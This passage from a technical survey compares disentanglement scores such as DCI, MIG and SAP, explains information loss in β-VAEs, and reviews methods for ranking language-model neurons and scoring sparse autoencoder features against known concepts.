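The practical test of agreement is whether a model chosen with one score also does well on another. Locatello and colleagues picked a score, a dataset and a seed at random and found the training method and regularisation strength that scored highest. They then trained with the same settings but a random seed, and checked whether the result at least matched a randomly chosen model. Over 10,000 trials, it did so this often:

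| Judged by | On the same dataset | On another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Another score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Choosing at random would succeed slightly more than half the time, because ties count as successes. Most of the advantage therefore disappears when the score changes, even on the same images. These figures are averages over all seven scores, including Modularity, so a pair such as MIG and DCI disentanglement would probably do better.

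Scores vary with the random seed, which limits how well any of them can be used to judge a training method. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in scores, the method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. On Shapes3D, the seed accounted for 43% of the variance in MIG but only 21% for DCI disentanglement, so comparing methods on that dataset would take more training runs with MIG than with DCI disentanglement.

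Carbonneau and colleagues ran a smaller version of this test before turning to their constructed representations. They trained β-VAEs on Cars3D and SmallNORB with six values of β, from 0.001 to 100, and six numbers of latents, from 2 to 64. They ranked the 36 resulting models by each measure and compared the rankings by Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

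Many of the correlations were weak and some were negative, even between measures meant to capture the same property. Researchers tuning the same model with different measures would have chosen different settings. The stronger correlations mostly had the same sign on both datasets, which suggests that the disagreements are partly systematic.

With 36 models, two unrelated rankings would have a Kendall correlation between about −0.23 and 0.23 in 95% of cases, so the weakest values are hard to distinguish from zero. The experiment also varied the number of latents, which Locatello and colleagues kept at ten. This number directly affects some scores. For example, adding unused latents raises DCI completeness but leaves MIG unchanged. The wide range of β also matters, because at high β a score can fall without any change in how the latents mix the factors.

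### Information loss in β-VAEs

Researchers raise β to push the latents towards independence, but MIG and SAP typically peak at a moderate β and then decline. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, argue that the decline comes from lost information. A β-VAE minimises reconstruction error plus β times a penalty, which grows as the distribution of the latents for a given image departs from a standard normal. The penalty is zero only if every image is given that same distribution, and the latents then carry no information about the image.

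They prove this for a linear model with normally distributed variables. With a single pixel $x$ and a single latent, the encoder computes $z=bx+w$, where $w$ is noise of variance $s$. The decoder predicts the pixel as $az$ and also learns the variance $r$ of its error. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives one condition for the decoder and one for the encoder:

$$\frac{a}{r}=\frac{b}{s},\qquad b=\frac{s}{\beta}\cdot\frac{a}{r}.$$

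Substituting the first into the second gives $b=b/\beta$. For $\beta>1$ the only solution is $b=0$, so the latent is pure noise. For many pixels and latents, Vu and colleagues apply the matrix versions of these conditions repeatedly. Each round introduces another factor of $1/\beta$. Because the encoder's noise variance cannot exceed 1, the encoder's weights after $n$ rounds are at most a constant times $\beta^{-n}$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

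As the encoder's weights approach zero, so does every correlation between a latent and a factor. Both entries that MIG or SAP compares then go to zero, so the gap between them disappears even if no latent ever mixed two factors.

The result also follows from counting bits. If the decoder can represent any distribution of images, each bit about the image that the latents retain lowers the reconstruction loss by one bit but adds at least β bits of penalty, so retaining information raises the total loss when β is above 1. Image decoders are usually more limited and predict each pixel separately given the latents. One bit about an object's position can then improve the prediction of hundreds of pixels and lower the reconstruction loss by far more than one bit. This probably explains why β-VAEs in practice keep useful latents even when β is well above 1.

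Vu and colleagues first simulated the linear model with 100 observed variables, ten latents and five factors, repeating each setting 50 times. SAP dropped abruptly to near zero once β exceeded 1, whether they iterated the equations or trained by gradient descent. They then trained convolutional β-VAEs with 15 latents on dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, using ten seeds and values of β from 1 to 256. MIG and SAP declined more gradually in these models, and the decline was most pronounced on MPI3D's photographs of a robot arm.

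To reverse it, Vu and colleagues added a penalty on squared reconstruction error, with weight λ, and trained for another 50,000 steps. Reconstruction improved, and MIG and SAP declined much less at high β. This supports the explanation, but the test is less independent than it seems. If the decoder's error variance is fixed at $r$ for every pixel, the new penalty has the same effect on the encoder as dividing β by $1+2\lambda r$. The experiment may therefore largely confirm that weaker regularisation preserves information. They also did not track a separate measure of mixing, such as DCI disentanglement, as β increased, so some of the decline in the convolutional models could still come from mixing.

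DCI disentanglement, by contrast, need not fall when the latent variables lose information. It can therefore diverge from MIG across a series of β-VAEs for a predictable reason, which checking informativeness would reveal.

Information loss can also make scores agree. If some models in a collection encode a lot of information about the factors and others encode almost none, MIG, SAP and the accuracy of any probe will tend to fall together. Locatello and colleagues found that most of their scores correlated with how accurately classifiers could predict the factors on the dSprites datasets and, to some degree, on Shapes3D, but they could not tell whether disentanglement explained the correlation or the scores partly measured informativeness.

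The proof concerns samples from the encoder, and a score computed by binning the encoder's means can miss the loss. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger regularisation in their β-VAEs made the sampled latents less correlated with one another but the means more correlated. They computed their disentanglement scores from the means.

### Which scores researchers report

Joshi and colleagues searched major machine learning conferences and a journal for papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis. Both fields study when a model can recover the true factors behind its data. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine on variance explained and two on DCI. None used MIG, and several used no standard measure.

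MCC gives high scores to mixed latents when factors are correlated, so its popularity is a concern in causal representation learning, where one factor often influences another. MCC was more common in papers on nonlinear independent component analysis (61%) than in those on causal representation learning (29%). The search did not include the word "disentanglement", so the counts are weak evidence about image models of the kind described above, for which researchers still report DCI and MIG together.

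*GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports DCI and MIG scores for six models that learn from videos of robots and people handling objects. The latents describe the change between two frames, and the dimensions of the robot's recorded action serve as factors. DCI, MIG and even Modularity ranked all six models in the same order, with DCI ranging from 0.49 to 0.88 and MIG from 0.28 to 0.68. In both DCI and MIG, the largest gap was between the paper's new model and the other five. That comparison is not quite equal, because the scores were computed with the new model's latents divided into four groups and each other model's latents as a single block. The new model's latents were also the most informative about the action, so part of its lead in MIG may come from how much they encode rather than how well they separate the factors.

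Rasal and colleagues found less agreement in their image autoencoders, which they trained on Shapes3D with ten seeds for each version. Three of the seven versions show the pattern:

| Version | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Original model with a different loss weighting | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Final method | 0.93 | 0.35 |

The last two versions score better than the original on both measures. The difference in MIG between those two is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.04, so it is weak evidence that the final method is worse. Across all seven versions, the rank correlation between the two measures' average scores is 0.63.

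The measures differ more in their levels than in their rankings. A disentanglement of 0.93 suggests that the problem is nearly solved, but a MIG of 0.35 suggests that most of it remains. Both could be accurate, since redundancy and missing information can each lower MIG without lowering disentanglement. Rasal and colleagues also average DCI, MIG and a third score into one number, which is 0.77 for the changed loss weighting and 0.76 for the final method. Completeness and the probe's error for each factor could show whether redundancy or missing information is responsible for the low MIG, but this average cannot.

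## Ranking neurons and sparse autoencoder features in language models

The teapot models had ten latents each, so one could read the whole latent-factor matrix. One layer of a language model may have thousands of neurons, so researchers tend to take one factor at a time, rank the neurons for it and examine the top few. The factors are usually properties of a word or a text, such as part of speech, tense or language. Researchers can rank the neurons by the weights of a probe fitted to all of them, or by a score for each neuron alone.

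### Ranking by probe weights

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) studied translation models that predate today's language models and had about 2,000 neurons in the encoder. They fitted a logistic regression to predict each word's part of speech from the neurons' activations, using an elastic-net penalty because the lasso tends to keep only one of several correlated neurons. For each tag, such as "verb", they ranked the neurons by the size of their weights. To combine these rankings into one, they took the top neurons that made up a small percentage of each tag's total weight, then raised the percentage step by step, adding the new neurons to the list each time.

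Nouns and verbs involved several dozen neurons each, but months of the year only a couple. To test the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept a tenth of the neurons, either from the top or from the bottom, and measured how well the probe still predicted English parts of speech. They did this with the original weights, setting the other neurons to zero, and again after retraining the probe on the neurons they had kept:

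| Neurons kept | Accuracy, original weights (%) | Accuracy, retrained probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 |

The large gap with the original weights is weak evidence about the ranking. The bottom neurons rank low because their weights are small, so a probe limited to them will almost inevitably fail if it keeps those weights. Retraining is a fairer test, and it shrinks the gap from 54 points to less than nine. The bottom neurons evidently carry much of the same information, which was redundant in the full probe. Guessing each word's most frequent tag without using any neurons gives 91.6% accuracy, more than the retrained probe achieves with the top tenth.

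### Adding one neuron at a time

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspected that ranking neurons by weight was fragile because weights depend on the correlations between neurons, the neurons' variances and the penalty. They preferred to rank neurons greedily, at each step adding the neuron that most improves a probe's predictions when combined with those already chosen. With neural-network probes, choosing 50 of 768 neurons this way would require training about 38,400 probes for each grammatical property.

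They avoided the retraining by assuming that, for each value $v$ of the property, the neurons follow a joint normal distribution with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance $\Sigma_v$. Deleting the entries for the unwanted neurons from $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$ gives the correct distribution for any subset $S$. One fit therefore supplies a probe for every subset:

$$p(v\mid z_S)\ \propto\ p(v)\;\mathcal N\big(z_S;\,\mu_{v,S},\,\Sigma_{v,S}\big).$$

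They added neurons according to the probe's log-likelihood on held-out data. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on mutual information, so each step searches for the neuron that raises this bound the most. The ranking therefore uses a marginal measure for the first neuron and a measure conditional on the neurons already added for later ones.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this procedure to 36 languages. On average, about 35 of the 768 neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, held most of the accessible information about a grammatical property. About ten were enough for fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. These figures give the size of one sufficient set. More neurons may be related to the property, because the procedure skips any neuron that duplicates one already selected.

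The study also shows why a normalised information score can be more useful than accuracy. The probe for Latin was right slightly over 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value did equally well, and the normalised information was close to zero.

The method's weak point is its assumption that neuron activations are normally distributed. For some properties, the estimated mutual information fell as the procedure added neurons, which true mutual information cannot do. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) attributes these drops to the normal distribution fitting some neurons poorly. The paper's own probe shares one set of parameters across all subsets of neurons and generally outperformed the weight-based method.

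### Separating the ranking from the probe

Both early studies tested a ranking with the same probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, since a strong probe can score well even on badly chosen neurons.

They compared the weight-based ranking, the greedy Gaussian ranking and their own marginal ranking, Probeless. Probeless averages each neuron's activation over the words with each value of the property, then adds up the absolute differences between these averages. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, a neuron's score is the absolute difference between its two means. Probeless doesn't use a probe, but its score depends on the neuron's scale, as a regression weight does.

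Antverg and Belinkov also reversed each of the three rankings and added a random one, then tested all seven with both the linear and the Gaussian probe. They repeated this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. In almost half of the combinations, the proper rankings beat the random one, which beat the reversed ones, whichever probe they used. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own top neurons. In others, the Gaussian probe fitted so poorly that, even with its own top neurons, it did worse than the linear probe did with random or reversed rankings.

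With ten neurons, the Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate than the linear one for six of the seven rankings. But it was also less selective in Hewitt and Liang's sense, so part of its accuracy probably came from memorising words. When Antverg and Belinkov held the probe fixed, the Gaussian ranking was better for small sets of neurons and the weight-based ranking for large ones. The linear probe did better with a few neurons from the Gaussian ranking than with the same number from its own weight-based ranking. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both. These results suggest that a single probe is weak evidence for a ranking, although all three rankings generally placed informative neurons above uninformative ones.

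### Choosing $k$ neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, compared mutual information with regression weights most directly. They studied seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and over 100 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a text is in French or a word is a past-tense verb. They used each method to choose $k$ neurons from a layer, then trained a new logistic regression on only those neurons. Retraining the same kind of probe for every method largely answers Antverg and Belinkov's objection.

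The score is F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and equals 1 for a perfect probe. Gurnee and colleagues took the best layer for each property and averaged over properties and models:

| Method of choosing neurons | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference between means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
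| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights with a lasso penalty | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The order of the methods changes with $k$, the number of neurons selected, as one would expect given that mutual information is a marginal measure and regression weights are conditional. Mutual information is better for choosing a single neuron, because a weight reflects what a neuron contributes alongside many others that are no longer included. The weights are better for choosing eight, because the eight neurons that are best individually tend to carry redundant information.

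Mutual information never beats the difference between means, which takes about a hundredth of the time. Part of the reason may be that the final probe is a logistic regression, which cannot use a neuron that responds to a property at both ends of its range. Mutual information can detect such neurons, but that doesn't help the probe. The study also limited most methods to the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest difference between means, and the search for the best set to the top 50. This saved time, but it removed many of the neurons that would be useful only in combination, along with those whose relationship to the property leaves their mean unchanged. The differences between the serious methods are small, at most two hundredths.

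Gurnee and colleagues found middle-layer neurons that seemed dedicated to one property, such as text being Python code. In early layers, many neurons instead responded to a wide range of unrelated phrases, and the combination of active neurons distinguished a phrase such as "social security" from others. They interpret this as superposition, in which a layer represents more properties than it has neurons. If so, ranking neurons cannot identify a dedicated neuron for most properties, because most don't have one.

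### Sparse autoencoders, splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. They take the list $a$ of a layer's activations and compute a longer list of latents $z$, from which they rebuild the original:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting how many latents are active at once. One published autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-9B model has about 131,000 latents, of which about 114 are active at a time. Researchers call the latents features.

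Feature splitting, where one concept is spread across several latents, is another case of the redundancy problem. Suppose half of all texts are about science, and ten latents are each active on a different tenth of those science texts. Together they identify the science texts perfectly, but each has only 0.05 bits of mutual information with the concept. A latent loosely related to science that agrees with the label on 65% of texts has 0.07 bits, so it would rank above all ten. A least-squares probe on all the latents would give equal weights to the ten and zero weight to the loosely related one. Ranking latents by their individual mutual information is even less reliable with a small sample. With 200 texts, the highest-scoring of 131,000 unrelated latents would typically reach about 0.07 bits by chance if they were active reasonably often.

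Absorption is a related failure that affects concepts at different levels of generality. Suppose one latent stands for animals and another for dogs. A text about a dog should activate both, but the autoencoder can save one active latent by letting the dog latent rebuild the "animal" part of the activations as well. The animal latent then responds to every animal except dogs. If half the texts mention an animal and a fifth of those mention a dog, the information changes as follows:

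| Information about "animal" (bits) | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Animal latent alone | 1 | 0.61 |
| Dog latent alone | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dog latent, given the animal latent | 0 | 0.39 |

Scoring the dog latent on its own doesn't show that it has taken over part of the general concept. Only the conditional measure changes, and with 131,000 latents it isn't possible to condition on all the others.

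### Scoring features against known concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 binary classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They selected the latents (typically 16 or 128) whose mean activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a lasso-penalised logistic regression to them. As a baseline, they fitted five kinds of probe to the model's original activations.

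For each task they then picked the method with the best validation score, first from the baselines alone and then with the autoencoder probes included. They picked an autoencoder probe on 14 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. The probes also gave no overall benefit with few examples or unbalanced classes, and they generally did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

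The study's examples of single latents show more clearly what a high score means. The study measures performance by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Another separated human from machine-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to punctuation, and the machine-written texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. Neither mutual information nor a probe's weight would have revealed these problems, since both measure the association within the sample.

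A low score can be misleading too. A latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences scored only 0.76 on a standard dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models relabel 1,000 of the sentences by majority vote, and the new labels differed from the originals for 25% of them. On those sentences, this single latent matched the new labels more often than a probe using 128 latents or one using the original activations.

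*SAEBench* (2025) brought several such tests together, including one for absorption, and has become the standard way to compare autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of its measures. One of them, sparse probing, scores an autoencoder by how well a few latents predict each concept. With one latent and five datasets, repeated runs on the same autoencoder gave an average accuracy of 0.722 with a standard deviation of 0.009. A version with Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets reduced the standard deviation to 0.001.

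To check whether the scores were also correct, Chanin generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 autoencoders on them. Scores from sparse probing with one latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely an autoencoder's latents matched the true features. Probing with 16 latents was less useful because nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, although their match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

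Two measures that switch latents off and record the effect on probes did worse, so switching latents off is not necessarily better evidence than a correlation. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the latents for one concept harms that concept's probe more than others. At its usual setting, its correlation with the true match was −0.03. Spurious correlation removal checks whether removing latents corrects a deliberately biased probe. It ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

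Even the better measures often fail to distinguish similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four similar variants of the same autoencoder design on activations from Gemma-2-2B, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants reliably, and four of those measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations rather than whether its latents matched concepts. Chanin also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features did as well as trained autoencoders on sparse probing. Any claim about trained features should therefore have to show that they outperform random ones.

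In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then computed DCI scores from a latent-factor matrix of impurity importances. For several types of autoencoder, disentanglement and informativeness were high but completeness was low. A sparse probe generally needed about ten latents before its accuracy levelled off. Feature splitting would produce this pattern.

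The high disentanglement scores should be treated with some caution, since Joshi and colleagues found that DCI can score even mixtures highly when there are many latents per factor. Mueller and colleagues' printed formula also omits dividing each row by its sum. As printed, it would give almost every latent in a large representation a score near 1. But the models' own neurons scored lower than the autoencoders, which suggests that the calculation included this step.

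### Encoded and used

Feature importance and mutual information are computed only from the latents and the factor, so they do not measure how the model later uses a latent. If a layer holds two copies of a word's tense and later layers depend on only one, both copies have the same mutual information with tense, and a lasso probe may well select the copy that has no effect.

Finding out whether the model uses a neuron requires changing the neuron's value and observing the output. Antverg and Belinkov first tested the rankings described above by setting the top-ranked neurons to zero. In layer 2 of multilingual BERT, they could usually remove about 400 of the 768 neurons without changing the model's predictions, so this test barely distinguished good rankings from bad ones.

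They then edited the neurons instead. To change a word from value $v$ to value $v'$, say from present to past tense, they moved each of the top $k$ neurons along the difference between its means for the two values:

$$z_i\ \to\ z_i+\alpha_i\big(\bar z_i(v')-\bar z_i(v)\big).$$

The step size $\alpha_i$ was 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and declined to zero for the lowest. An edit counted as a success if the model predicted the same word with only the property changed, such as "made" in place of "makes". For gender in Spanish, editing 50 neurons in layer 2 changed the prediction in 49% of cases, and 37% were successes. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero produced 1% errors and no successes. An ablation that has little effect is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a neuron.

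Antverg and Belinkov stopped adding neurons once the success rate levelled off. Averaging their published results for English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender over three layers gives:

| Ranking | Successful edits (%) | Neurons edited |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 32 | 79 |
| Greedy Gaussian | 25 | 96 |
| Probeless | 36 | 44 |

Probeless was usually the worst ranking for prediction but the best for choosing which neurons to edit. The Gaussian ranking, which predicted best from small sets of neurons, was the worst for editing. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same. The result is good evidence that the prediction and editing tests can disagree, but weaker evidence that Probeless finds the neurons the model uses. Probeless ranks each neuron by the difference between its means, and the edit moves the neuron by that same difference.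 For a given number of neurons, the edit therefore tends to change those chosen by Probeless the most.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that ablating single neurons that predicted facts about people, such as occupation, had very little effect on the model's ability to state those facts. They suggest that either an earlier layer had already computed the fact or other neurons encoded it too.

Mueller and colleagues made the comparison for sparse autoencoders. For each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, they took the latent most correlated with it and set it to five times its largest observed value. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure how far each concept had shifted. Their selectivity score divides the intended effect by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts. The score averaged 0.29 for one common type of autoencoder on Pythia-70M.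 The other concepts have seven to nine values in total, so the typical unintended effect was roughly 40% to 50% as large as the intended one. The best type they tested on that model averaged 0.84, but the same type averaged only 0.45 on Gemma-2-2B.

High disentanglement had suggested that each latent would affect only one concept. Changing two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the unintended effects did not come from interference between latents. Mueller and colleagues point to a finding by Arad and colleagues (2025) that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. A latent that detects only one concept could therefore still be the wrong one to change. The size of the intervention may also cause some of the side effects, because setting a latent to five times its normal maximum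 puts the model in a state that no real sentence produces, much as shuffling gives a probe unrealistic inputs.
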